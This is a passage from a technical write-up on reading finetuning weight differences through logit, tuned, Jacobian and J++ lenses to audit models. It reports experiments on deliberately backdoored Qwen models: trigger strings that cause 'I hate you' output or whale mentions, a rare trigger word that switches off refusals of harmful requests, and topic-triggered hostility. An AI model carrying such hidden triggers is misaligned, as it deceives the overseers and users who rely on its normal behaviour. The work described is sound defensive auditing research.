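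This makes the gradient much easier to read. Instead of thousands of columns, one can decode a handful of vectors of residual-stream size. These are the backward vectors for the down projection and the inputs for the first MLP matrix. Katz and colleagues did this for 100 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements with false replacement answers, using a single step of plain gradient descent for each. When they edited small GPT-2 to complete "Obama grew up in" with *Paris*, the down projection's backward vectors decoded to *Paris* in most layers, and sometimes to related words such as *Macron*. The target appears at the bottom of the decoded token lists because its coefficient in the gradient, $p_c - 1$, is negative. Subtracting the gradient puts it at the top.

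The prompt "Pikachu is a type of", with the new answer *music*, shows both halves of the formula. In the upper layers of GPT-2 XL, the final token's backward vectors had *Pokémon* at one end of the list and *music* at the other. The update removes the answer the model predicted and adds the new one.

Near-zero vectors projected to meaningless lists of tokens. In one layer of GPT-2 medium, the smallest columns of the gradient decoded to a comma, *the* and *and*, the same tokens as a vector of zeros. Projections in the earliest layers were also harder to interpret. Residual connections carry the last layer's backward vector to every earlier layer, but the layers in between add their own terms, which the section on middle layers covers.

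Katz and colleagues call their account of how an MLP stores an edit "imprint and shift". The edit adds copies of the first matrix's inputs to the weights of some hidden units and subtracts them from others, which changes how strongly those units respond to similar inputs. In the down projection, the edit shifts what these units write towards the new answer's unembedding vector.

They also tested the second half of this account directly. They skipped the backward pass and added the outer product of the target token's unembedding vector and the hidden activations at the last position to a single down projection of GPT-2 XL. On 1,000 CounterFact edits, this changed the answer to the edited prompt about as reliably as specialised editing methods. It did worse than one of them, ROME, on paraphrases and at leaving other facts unchanged. So adding a token's own vector to the weights is enough to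 make the model produce the token, but what the model learns is rather shallow.

### From one step to a whole finetune

A finetune takes hundreds or thousands of steps, usually with a more complicated optimiser. For plain stochastic gradient descent, *Task Vector Descent* (2026) expands the total change in the weights as

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, G + \eta^2 C + O(\eta^3).$$

Here $G$ is the sum of all batch gradients, each computed at the starting weights, and $C$ corrects for the weights having moved by the time later batches arrive. When the correction is small, the weight difference is approximately a sum of updates like the one above. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) reports that the first epoch (one pass through the data) dominates finetuning, and that the gradients of the first five epochs have a cosine above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient. *Model Merging* (2026) describes the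 same pattern, but on image benchmarks, so it's only suggestive for language models.

If every position had the same hidden activations, the total output direction of the summed updates would be $W_U^\top(n - \hat n)$, where $n_k$ is the number of times token $k$ occurs in the finetuning data and $\hat n_k$ is its expected count under the base model, the sum of its predicted probabilities. Frequent tokens therefore need not dominate the result. For example, if *the* occurs 5,000 times with an expected count of 4,980, and *whale* occurs 800 times with an expected count of 2, the differences are 20 for *the* and 798 for *whale*.

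Frequent tokens do appear in the weight difference when finetuning changes how often they occur. If the new answers are shorter than the base model's, or always open with the same phrase, the surplus of full stops or opening words can exceed that of any topic word. Real activations also vary, so the counts cancel only across contexts with similar activations. The probabilities also change during training. Once the model gives *whale* a probability of 0.95 in the right places, further examples hardly strengthen the *whale* direction in the weights.

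Most finetunes use Adam, an optimiser that divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each entry. If the gradient has rank one, so does the update, but its output direction consists of the signs of the original direction's entries. If those entries are roughly normally distributed, the cosine between the two directions is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, so a clear token would probably still be readable. When the gradient is a sum of many outer products, tokens are harder to read, because taking signs generally raises the rank and spreads the content over more singular directions.

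Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, measured Adam's effect on the query and key matrices of Pythia-410M. The raw gradients put 7.6 to 10 times as much into the 50 main directions of the matrices' inputs as random updates would, while Adam's steps put in 3.1 to 5.9 times as much. Query and key matrices read from the residual stream, and Ruscio and Thompson did not make the same comparison for matrices that write to it.

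Momentum averages successive gradients, so it only changes how much each one counts. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step, which adds a faint negative copy of the base matrix to the difference. This effect is tiny for a short finetune. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their "I hate you" model for 225 steps at a learning rate of at most $2\cdot10^{-5}$, so a common decay setting of 0.01 would shrink the weights by less than one part in 20,000. A much longer run could leave visible traces of the base model's strong directions in the difference.

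In LoRA, $B$ normally starts at zero, so plain gradient descent would fill its columns only with combinations of the same backward vectors.

### Evidence that broad finetunes write elsewhere

Ruscio and Thompson also checked where real updates point, and their results are less favourable. They took 14 pairs of a base model and a version finetuned to follow instructions or human preferences, from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. For each writer, they computed the share of the update's squared size that falls within the 50 directions $W_U$ amplifies most, divided by the share for a random update. The average ratio was 1.10, where 1 is chance, and no pair exceeded 1.21.

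The gradients are already concentrated in a few directions before Adam processes them, so Adam isn't the cause. In OLMo 2 1B, 50 of 2,048 directions held 55–59% of the variance of the gradients that reached the writers' outputs during supervised finetuning. But these directions hardly overlapped with $W_U$'s top 50 (0.026 to 0.029, where chance is 0.024). The overlap was large only early in pretraining. In Pythia-410M, it peaked at five times chance around step 1,000 and then fell.

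These numbers are lower than one might expect if finetuning simply wrote unembedding vectors into every layer, but the measure can miss a good deal. The entries of $y-p$ add up to zero, so anything that all rows of $W_U$ share drops out of the update, and the most amplified directions probably contain much of that shared part. Tokens can also be readable outside these directions. In another experiment on Pythia-410M, Ruscio and Thompson built a direction from the unembedding vectors of some target words and halved the writers' output along it. When they used only the part of the direction outside the top 50, the target words' probabilities still fell to about a quarter. The averages also cover all layers, while the simple formula holds only for the last one. Still, the low numbers are a reason not to expect a tidy token list from a broad instruction finetune just because the gradient formula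 contains $W_U$.

### Adapters that add almost the same vector everywhere

Narrow finetunes can be much simpler. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied finetunes in which Gemma 3 12B learns something its training examples never state. In one task, the model learns to always choose the riskier (or the safer) of two options, without labels for which is riskier, and must later describe its attitude to risk. In another, it learns distances and compass directions from "City 12345" to other cities and must identify the city, for example as Tokyo. In a third, it learns to predict the outputs of a disguised function such as $3x+2$ and must identify the function.

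A rank-64 LoRA adapter on the down projection of a single well-chosen layer often did as well as adapters on all layers, or better. Wang and colleagues then looked at the vectors that this adapter added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The cosines between pairs of these 40 vectors almost always had an absolute value close to 1, so an adapter that could write in 64 directions was in effect using only one, whatever the text. The outer-product form suggests a possible reason. If hidden activations share a large component, every input matches the stored patterns in a similar way and receives a similar mixture of the written directions.

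Replacing the adapter with a fixed vector along this direction reproduced much of the behaviour on the function task, though less reliably. When Wang and colleagues decoded the vectors, the top ten tokens at layer 22 for the model trained to play safe included *cautious*, *cautions*, *lowering* and words for "reduce" or "less" in several other languages, along with *clarinet*. They had trained the adapter with a version of Adam, so Adam does not necessarily destroy readability. Counting surplus tokens doesn't obviously explain this list, since each training answer is just a choice of option. Layer 22 is well before the output, so the adapter could lower the training error by writing a general concept that later layers turn into the right choice.

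For Tokyo, however, the top tokens were fragments and unrelated words such as *teger*, *URI* and *engender*, and the function vectors were no more readable. Vectors trained directly for the same function with different random seeds had low cosine similarity with each other, so many different directions can do the same job, and few of them need to align with a token. Wang and colleagues found their directions by running the adapter on text, whereas an SVD of the weights ignores which inputs occur and so might not rank the same direction first.

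### Several meanings in one direction

Training for a broader skill gives a different result, even when the adapter can write only one direction per matrix. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained rank-one adapters on every attention and MLP matrix of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapters had less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the base model has weights, yet they recovered 73–90% of the improvement from full finetuning on three mathematics and science benchmarks.

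Each adapter produces one number per token, which measures how strongly the token matches the adapter's input pattern. Ward and colleagues collected the texts on which each of the 448 adapters was most active and had a language model judge whether they shared a theme. Only 22% of the adapters had one clear meaning. The researchers then used all 448 numbers together to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of its roughly 2,000 features, 62% had a clear meaning, such as expressions of hesitation like *Hmm* or the formula for the volume of a sphere. So the adapters had learned many specific things, but represented them as combinations across layers and matrices.

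They examined when the adapters are active, not which tokens their output directions promote. But a rank-one writer always adds the same direction, varying only in sign and strength, so if it is active in a mixture of contexts, its token list is probably mixed too. They also tried steering the model by adding the directions artificially, but the results were inconclusive. They saw no effect until they used more than 50 times the normal strength, and then the model mostly kept writing *Wait* and backtracking. When they switched off adapters one at a time, those on the MLP gate projections had the largest average effect on the model's predictions. Gate projections are readers, so decoding only the writers would miss the changes that mattered most here.

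## Decoding directions written in the middle layers

The last MLP is the easy case. Most writers have many layers between them and the output, and those layers respond to whatever an update adds. Suppose layer $\ell+1$ adds $F_{\ell+1}(h_\ell)$ to the residual stream. A small change $u$ in $h_\ell$ then leaves that layer as $u + F'_{\ell+1}u$, where $F'$ is the matrix of the layer's derivatives. Leaving aside other positions in the text, the remaining layers together multiply $u$ by

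$$K_\ell = (I + F'_L)\cdots(I + F'_{\ell+2})(I + F'_{\ell+1}).$$

This matrix is the Jacobian of the final residual stream with respect to the stream at layer $\ell$. Each $I$ stands for a residual connection, which passes $u$ on unchanged. The logit lens keeps only this unchanged copy, so it assumes $K_\ell = I$. This works if the later layers hardly respond to $u$, or if their responses favour the same tokens. Training doesn't enforce either condition, so the model can store the idea of a whale along any direction at layer 10, as long as later layers turn it into something close to the row for *whale*.

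### Where the logit lens fails

Belrose and colleagues collected the first systematic evidence of this in 2023. They compared the covariance matrices of the residual stream, which describe the directions along which its vectors vary, at different layers of Pythia 12B. The matrices were less similar the farther apart the layers were, and the final layer's matrix often differed sharply from those just before it. The gradual drift became visible only after the researchers removed two coordinates with enormous variance.

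They also checked whether the logit lens favours some tokens regardless of the text. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability, over many passages, as the model's output does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits (measured as KL divergence) at most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of the smallest Pythia model they compared and one about 75 times its size differed by only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the most recent input token.

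These tests decoded activations, and part of the problem goes away for weight differences. The logit lens ignores the non-zero vector that later layers add on average. A direction from $\Delta W$ is a change to the residual stream, so this average vector cancels out if it is the same before and after the change. The drift remains a problem because it affects how later layers transform the change itself.

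### The tuned lens

The remedy that Belrose and colleagues proposed is to learn a correction for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ translates from the coordinates of layer $\ell$ to those of the final layer, and $b_\ell$ stands in for the average output of the layers in between. Both start at values that leave the hidden state unchanged, and training adjusts them to match the lens's probabilities to the model's final ones as closely as possible, using 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The trained lens had much lower bias and predicted the next token better than the logit lens on every model tested. To decode a weight direction with it, one would use $A_\ell u$ and leave out $b_\ell$, because $b_\ell$ would add the same tokens to every list.

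An auditor would normally fit a lens on the base model and use it on directions from the finetune, so the lens needs to still work after finetuning. Belrose and colleagues trained a tuned lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model finetuned from it. Compared with a lens trained on Vicuna, the LLaMA lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output on general text, and no worse on conversations. This suggests that ordinary finetuning only slightly changes the coordinates the layers share, though the test again used activations rather than weight differences.

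The main objection to the tuned lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), the Anthropic paper that introduced the Jacobian lens. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' summary, the tuned lens's training objective is correlational rather than causal. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the model presumably represents *heart* somewhere in its middle layers, but the tuned lens tends to decode *four* there because it is trained to predict the model's output.

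This problem could be worse for weight updates than for activations. Suppose two patterns almost always occur together in ordinary text, but later layers respond to only one of them. Both patterns predict the output equally well, so training the lens does little to distinguish them. But a finetune can write one without the other. If it writes the one that later layers don't respond to, the tuned lens may return a convincing list of tokens for a direction that has no effect.

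The lens's training is correlational, but Belrose and colleagues also ran causal tests. They erased the directions that most affect the lens's output from the model's activations, and found that these directions tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's output too.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, doesn't learn to predict the output. It measures what the later layers do to a small change. Through attention, a change at position $t$ can affect the final residual stream at every later position $t'$ as well as at $t$ itself, so there is a Jacobian for each such pair. Gurnee and colleagues average all of them:

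$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The average covers starting positions, later positions and 1,000 prompts similar to pretraining text. It is meant to separate the words a direction generally promotes from its effects in one particular prompt. For example, a direction that pushes towards *heart* may promote *four* in a prompt about chambers, but across many contexts it should mostly promote *heart* and related words.

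To compute the matrix, one runs the model on a prompt and then backpropagates once for each coordinate of the final residual stream. Each backward pass yields one row of the Jacobian. According to *Anthropic's J-lens a research engineer's analysis*, a post on LessWrong, the same pass yields that row for every earlier layer, because backpropagation goes through them all. For GPT-2 small, this means 768 backward passes per prompt, or 768,000 for 1,000 prompts. That is a lot for such a small model, but it only has to be done once, and decoding each direction afterwards takes just one extra matrix multiplication. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 WikiText passages of at most 128 tokens.

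The reference code sums the effects on later positions and then averages over starting positions, whereas the formula averages over all pairs. For prompts of equal length, the results differ only by a constant factor, which doesn't affect the ranking. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where activations are atypical because many attention heads attend to those positions by default.

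Decoding an output direction $u$ of a weight difference then takes one more step than with the logit lens:

$$s_J(u) = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell u).$$

Setting $J_\ell = I$ gives the logit lens, and the two methods are identical at the last layer. Normalisation discards the length of $J_\ell u$, which measures how much later layers amplify or dampen the direction, so this length is worth reporting next to the list, as with the singular values.

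The J-lens works poorly in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues describe its output in roughly the first third of a model as noisy and largely uninterpretable. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the lens is most informative at about 38–92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The upper limit matters less for weight directions. When applied to activations in the last layers, the lens shows little beyond the model's next word, but a weight direction from those layers need not resemble the next word. The lens can also show only single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to write can appear only in pieces or through related words.

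It isn't clear that the J-lens improves on the logit lens in small models. The LessWrong post *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. At the first layer tested, the J-lens ranked it 2,759th and the logit lens ranked it 43rd. Part of the logit lens's success came from the constant vector in GPT-2's final normalisation, which favours frequent tokens. Without that vector, the ranks worsened to 40,992 and 910, but the logit lens stayed ahead. Next-token rank is an imperfect test of the J-lens, which also includes effects on later words. But the gap is so large that one shouldn't assume the J-lens is better on a new model without checking.

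### The J++-lens

Averaging over all positions mixes places where the model is doing very different things. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) address this in *J++ Lens*. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the method, it first sorts the activations of each layer into eight clusters by similarity and averages the Jacobian separately within each. It then combines the eight matrices:

$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\, J_{\ell,i}.$$

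The weights $w_{\ell,i}$ are fitted on tasks with a known hidden step, such as the question about the heart's chambers, so that the lens shows that step (*heart*). The fit uses only questions that the model answers correctly. Clusters whose Jacobians produce incoherent lists get small or even negative weights. A negative weight can cancel irrelevant tokens that several clusters raise, but the result is then no longer an average of anything the model does. The fitted lens is still one matrix per layer and takes as little compute to use as the J-lens.

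The other change is to the backward pass. An exact derivative goes through every normalisation and gated MLP, and its errors build up over many layers. The J++-lens uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which replaces some derivatives with simpler factors. A related post, *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, gives three such rules. The first treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant. The second holds $\sigma(z)$ fixed in the activation function SiLU, $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the slope is $\sigma(z)$. At $z=-2$ this gives 0.12, whereas the true slope is −0.09, so the rule can change the sign of a unit's contribution. The third halves the gradient through each side of a gate, because a product would otherwise count twice.

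The R-lens adds only these rules to the J-lens, so comparing the two gives some idea of what the modified pass contributes. For the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens showed *basketball* at the word *Jordan* from layer 4 onwards, while the J-lens did so only from layer 20. On 30 questions with a hidden step, removing the R-lens's direction for that step from the activations reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens's direction did in most models. These results support the rules, even though they give up the exact derivative. The R-lens had no readout advantage in the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size. It has no clusters or fitted weights, so these results don't show whether those parts of the J++-lens help.

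Each of these lenses requires choices beyond the model's own weights.

| Lens | Matrix applied before $W_U$ | Depends, besides the model, on |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | identity | nothing |
| Tuned lens | trained $A_\ell$ | a text corpus and a training procedure |
| J-lens | average Jacobian | a text corpus and the choice of positions |
| J++-lens | weighted sum of eight modified Jacobians | a text corpus, the clustering, the LRP rules and labelled tasks |

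In an audit, the labelled tasks can't leak the finetune's content because they are unrelated to it. But tuning a lens on them favours the kind of concept that answers a factual question, so the lens might be worse at showing, for example, a tone or a formatting habit.

### Why a Jacobian suits weight updates

A simple, unpublished derivation gives a reason to expect a Jacobian decoder to fit weight updates in particular. We first ignore the normalisation, all effects between positions, and the differences between contexts, so that the same matrix $J_\ell$ describes the later layers everywhere.

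In the last layer, a training step writes the direction $q = W_U^\top(y-p)$, where $y$ marks the correct token and $p$ holds the predicted probabilities. For an earlier layer, backpropagation has to carry $q$ back through the layers in between, which multiplies it by the transpose of their Jacobian. The step at layer $\ell$ is therefore

$$\Delta W = \eta\, J_\ell^\top W_U^\top (y-p)\, m^\top .$$

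The two lenses turn its output direction into the scores

$$s_{\text{logit}} = W_U J_\ell^\top W_U^\top (y-p), \qquad s_{J} = W_U J_\ell J_\ell^\top W_U^\top (y-p).$$

The matrix in the second formula is a matrix times its own transpose, so it is positive semi-definite: for any vector $x$, the product $x^\top W_U J_\ell J_\ell^\top W_U^\top x$ equals $\lVert J_\ell^\top W_U^\top x\rVert^2$ and can't be negative. Setting $x = y-p$ gives

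$$s_c - \sum_k p_k s_k \;\ge\; 0,$$

where $s_c$ is the J-lens score of the correct token. So the correct token scores at least as high as the average token, weighted by what the model expected. It scores strictly higher unless the step writes nothing at all.

For the logit lens, the same quantity is $q^\top J_\ell^\top q$, which can have either sign. Writing $J_\ell = I + R$ gives $\lVert q\rVert^2 + q^\top R\, q$, where $R$ is what the later layers add to the unchanged copy of their input. If $R$ shortens every vector, the sum stays positive. This condition is most plausible near the output, where few layers remain, so the logit lens should work well there.

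In the two-coordinate model from earlier, *whale* = (1, 0), *sorry* = (0, 1) and *the* = (0.7, 0.7). The correct token is *whale*, and the model was almost certain of *sorry*, so $q = (1, -1)$. Suppose the update is in a middle layer and the later layers rotate every vector by a quarter turn, sending $(a, b)$ to $(b, -a)$. Backpropagation then makes the update write (1, 1). The logit lens gives *the* a score of 1.4 and *whale* and *sorry* 1 each. The J-lens first applies the later layers' rotation, which turns (1, 1) into (1, −1), and gives *whale* 1, *the* 0 and *sorry* −1.

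Reading both signs of the direction doesn't help the logit lens here, since *whale* and *sorry* score equally under either sign. It would have recovered *whale* if the later layers had reversed the vector completely, but a sideways rotation can hide a token in the lists for both signs.

The guarantee covers only comparisons between the correct token and tokens the model expected, so a token with a predicted probability near zero can still come first, as *piano* did in the earlier example with *dolphin*. The J-lens also multiplies by the Jacobian a second time, which squares its singular values. If later layers amplify one direction tenfold and leave another alone, the first gets a hundred times the weight in $J_\ell J_\ell^\top q$. Tokens along strongly amplified directions could then rise in the lists of many layers, regardless of what the model learned in finetuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues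 did find the same unrelated tokens in many layers with the J-lens.

Multiplying by the inverse of $J_\ell^\top$ instead would avoid the squaring and recover $q$ exactly in this idealised setting. But it would amplify any noise along directions that the later layers dampen. And it would identify the output error that would have produced the update, whereas the J-lens estimates what the update does.

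The biggest simplification is using the same Jacobian for training and decoding. Training uses the Jacobian $K_c$ of each context $c$, so the J-lens returns $W_U J_\ell K_c^\top W_U^\top(y-p)$, and this product is no longer positive semi-definite. If the finetuning contexts resemble the text used to fit $J_\ell$, the two Jacobians should be similar enough for the argument to hold roughly. It would be less reliable for a finetune on code decoded with a lens fitted on encyclopaedia articles. Through attention, an update at one position also receives gradient from errors at later positions, which the J-lens covers only on average. A real finetune also takes many steps with Adam and changes the later layers along the way, and the SVD decomposes only the sum of these updates.

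### Which directions the J-lens favours

How well an average Jacobian represents the individual ones has already led to disagreement. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, connect it to ordinary regression. Let $f(h)$ be the average final residual stream at the current and later positions, as a function of the activation $h$ at layer $\ell$. If $h$ follows a normal distribution, then

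$$\mathbb{E}\big[\partial f/\partial h\big] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\;\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares linear prediction of $f(h)$ from $h$. Under this assumption, averaging causal effects and fitting a regression give the same matrix, which weakens the contrast between causal and correlational lenses. The tuned lens would still differ, since it fits only the next-token probabilities.

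In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reject the assumption that transformer activations are normally distributed, because the activations have heavy tails and a few values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues do include an error term for non-normality. In Qwen3-8B, that error and the error from treating the layers as linear both shrank as the starting layer approached the output, which is consistent with the poor readouts in early layers. The regression view is therefore probably a fair approximation in late layers but a poor one in early layers.

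Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the squared size of the Jacobians. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or its close neighbours, and others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. The J-lens is therefore less of a broad average than its formula suggests. Keeping only the 10–20% of positions with the largest Jacobians made the lens better at showing correct intermediate concepts.

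Ostrow and colleagues ask instead which directions survive the averaging. Let $K$ be the Jacobian for one context and one distance between positions, and $G_c$ its average over distances within context $c$. For a direction $v$ of length one, they split the length of the lens's output into three factors:

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert Kv\rVert}_{\text{magnitude}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_c v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}\lVert Kv\rVert}}_{\text{lag coherence}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\lVert J_\ell v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_c v\rVert}}_{\text{context coherence}} .$$

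The first is large if later layers amplify the direction. The second is close to 1 if the direction affects the next word and later words in the same way, as a direction for the document's topic might. It is lower if the effect changes from word to word, as with a direction for parts of speech. The third, context coherence, is close to 1 if the effect is the same in different contexts. For example, if a direction pushes the final stream by (1, 0) in half of all contexts and by (0, 1) in the other half, the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the context coherence is 0.71. If the two pushes are exactly opposite, the context coherence is zero and the lens returns nothing, even though the direction has a strong effect in every context.

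The equation is exact because the denominators cancel. Ostrow and colleagues tested its predictions on an optimal statistical filter and a toy transformer trained on artificial sequences, where they could set the coherence of each hidden variable. They also showed that, in four open language models, the singular values of the average Jacobian differ visibly from those of individual Jacobians.

If this carries over to weight updates, the J-lens should work better for a finetune that raises a topic, such as whales, than for one whose written directions mean different things in different contexts. It may or may not work for backdoors, because the usual lens averages over ordinary text that doesn't contain the trigger. The lens can still translate the written direction if later layers handle it the same way with and without the trigger. Otherwise, the token list describes what the direction would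 do in text where the backdoor never fires.

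## What the readings recover in models with known training

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their own models so that they would know what each finetune taught and could check whether the token lists named it. They took the strongest output directions of each weight difference and decoded them with the logit lens, the J-lens and the J++-lens. They also ran two methods that compare the models' activations or outputs on text, and scored all the methods in the same way.

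### Five planted behaviours

All the models are finetunes of Qwen3.5-4B. Each has a behaviour that appears only under a certain condition, and each closely follows a backdoor from earlier research:

- A trigger string makes the model drop its answer and write "I hate you" over and over.
- Another trigger string makes the model work a fact or comparison about whales into an otherwise normal answer.
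- A rare trigger word makes the model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refuses. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained this behaviour twice, once by full finetuning and once with a LoRA adapter of rank 8.
- Any prompt about classical music makes the model bring up whales.
- Any prompt about Elon Musk makes the model take a negative view of him.

An older Qwen model of about the same size wrote the normal answers in the training data, because their familiar style should limit how much finetuning changes the model beyond the planted behaviour. For the last two behaviours, the data also included normal answers to near-miss prompts, such as those about other kinds of music or 20 other public figures. These train the model not to bring up whales, for example, whenever someone mentions a song.

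Scoring a list requires target tokens, chosen in advance, that a good list should rank high. To find candidates, Petrowitsch and colleagues had each model and a matched control finetune (trained on the same prompts, but always with normal answers) respond to the same 100 prompts with the trigger. They gave each token $t$ the weight

$$w(t) = p_1(t)\,\log\frac{p_1(t)}{p_0(t)},$$

where $p_1$ is the token's frequency in the backdoored model's answers and $p_0$ its frequency in the control's answers. They added one to every count so that no frequency is zero. A token gets a large weight only if the backdoored model uses it often and much more often than the control does. From the resulting list they picked by hand the words that name the behaviour.

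The compliant model has no characteristic words, since its answers depend on what the user asked for. The words chosen for it were instead refusal words that it uses *less* than its control does. This works for weight differences because every direction is decoded with both signs, so a direction that pushes the model away from *sorry* puts *sorry* near the top of one of its two lists.

| Behaviour | Shown with trigger | Shown without | Target tokens |
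|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 100% | 1% | *hate* |
| Whales, trigger string | 94% | 0% | *whale*, *whales*, *ocean*, *marine*, *blue* |
| Compliance, full finetune | 95% | 0% | 15 words such as *sorry*, *illegal*, *harmful* |
| Compliance, LoRA | 73% | 5% | the same words except *cannot* |
| Whales, classical music | 79% | 2% | the same whale tokens |
| Hostility to Musk | 100% | 1% | 12 words such as *broken*, *reckless*, *erratic* |

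Only the best-ranked target counts, which favours larger target sets. In a random ordering of the 72,558 merged tokens, a single target would on average come about 36,000th, the best of five about 12,000th and the best of fifteen about 4,500th. Some tokens rank high whatever the direction, so real lists are not random orderings, but the size of the target set alone can't explain ranks in the single or double digits.

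### How high the target tokens rank

With the settings described earlier (eight directions per layer, layers 8 to 31), the target tokens had these fused ranks:

| Behaviour | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Whales, trigger string | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| Compliance, full finetune | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 |
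| Hostility to Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 |

Even the logit lens ranks a target within the top 0.1% of the vocabulary for every model, although most of these directions come from layers far from the output. The J++-lens does better for all six models and ranks a target among the top ten tokens for five of them.

For the model with the whale trigger string, the J++-lens list starts with *whale*, *the*, *for*, *s*, *t*, *i* and *who*. *Whale* is the only content word among these, so an auditor who had no idea what to look for would probably notice it. The logit lens list starts with *for*, *s*, *v*, *t*, *wh*, *n* and *i*. The fragment *wh* would help only someone who already suspected whales, and the first target is 27 entries down. A fused rank of 28 out of 72,558 is therefore very good statistically but only fairly useful to a reader.

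For the LoRA model, the refusal words rank about as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so their rank shows only that the finetune changed something about refusal, not that a trigger turns it off.

### Why the J-lens does better in single layers than overall

The J-lens gives a worse fused rank than the logit lens for all six models, even though it usually does better within single layers. The whale words in the model with the trigger string have a median rank of 48 across the 24 layers with the logit lens and 7 with the J-lens. In the classical-music model, the medians are 158 and 15.5. The J-lens has the better median for every model except "I hate you", where *hate* has a median rank of 1.5 with the logit lens and 9 with the J-lens.

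Petrowitsch and colleagues attribute this to the other tokens in the lists. The J-lens ranks the same unrelated tokens highly in many layers, and the fusion rule gives higher scores to tokens that rank consistently high. For example, if *whale* ranks seventh in all 24 layers, its fused score is $24/67 = 0.358$. If *for* ranks third in all 24, it scores $24/63 = 0.381$ and beats *whale*, as would any other function word that ranks above seventh in every layer.

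If the unrelated tokens differed from layer to layer, *whale* could rank only 48th in every layer and still score well above them, because ranking first in a single layer adds little to a token's fused score.

The contrast is less clear in the real lists, because function words also fill the top of the logit lens list for the whale model. With the J-lens, however, they fill all of the first ten places, which may be due to the squared amplification discussed in the previous section. The J++-lens can cancel such tokens with its negative weights, which may be why it keeps the good ranks within layers (medians from 2.5 to 8.5) and does not lose them in the fusion.

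### How many directions to keep

The comparison between the logit lens and the J-lens also depends on the number of directions. Petrowitsch and colleagues repeated the ranking with up to sixteen directions per layer:

| Behaviour | Logit lens, 8 → 16 | J-lens, 8 → 16 | J++-lens, 8 → 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 → 15 | 24 → 30 | 2 → 3 |
| Whales, trigger string | 28 → 43 | 43 → 3 | 1 → 1 |
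| Compliance, full finetune | 11 → 27 | 14 → 26 | 7 → 9 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 14 → 23 | 15 → 17 | 1 → 1 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 → 121 | 69 → 14 | 4 → 1 |
| Hostility to Musk | 31 → 56 | 85 → 73 | 20 → 20 |

The J-lens beats the logit lens for four of the six models with sixteen directions, but for none with eight. Its poor fused ranks are therefore partly due to the cutoff Petrowitsch and colleagues chose. Going from eight directions to sixteen makes the logit lens worse for every model, as expected if the weaker directions mostly add unrelated tokens, and hardly changes the J++-lens.

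Keeping fewer directions helps some models and hurts others. For the LoRA model, one direction per layer is enough to put a refusal word first with all three lenses. Its adapter can change each matrix in only eight directions, and the strongest ones seem to contain the relevant changes. The Musk model needs more directions. With the J++-lens, its first target comes 63rd with one direction, 136th with two and 20th with eight. Hostility appears in many different words, which may be why its traces are spread over more directions. An auditor doesn't know which case applies, so it would make sense to look at several cutoffs rather than rely on one merged list.

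Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model once and did not measure how much the ranks vary between random seeds, so they advise treating gaps of a few ranks in these tables as ties. By that standard, the logit lens and the J-lens are about equal on both compliant models at eight directions. The J++-lens leads by much more than a few ranks on the two whale models.

### Reading activations instead of weights

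Both rival methods run the two models on ordinary text. The Activation Difference Lens, or ADL, comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. One feeds 10,000 web passages to both models and records the residual stream at the first five positions. For each layer $\ell$ and position $p$, one then averages over the passages $x$ and subtracts:

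$$\delta_{\ell,p} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{\text{finetuned}}_{\ell,p}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,p}(x)\big].$$

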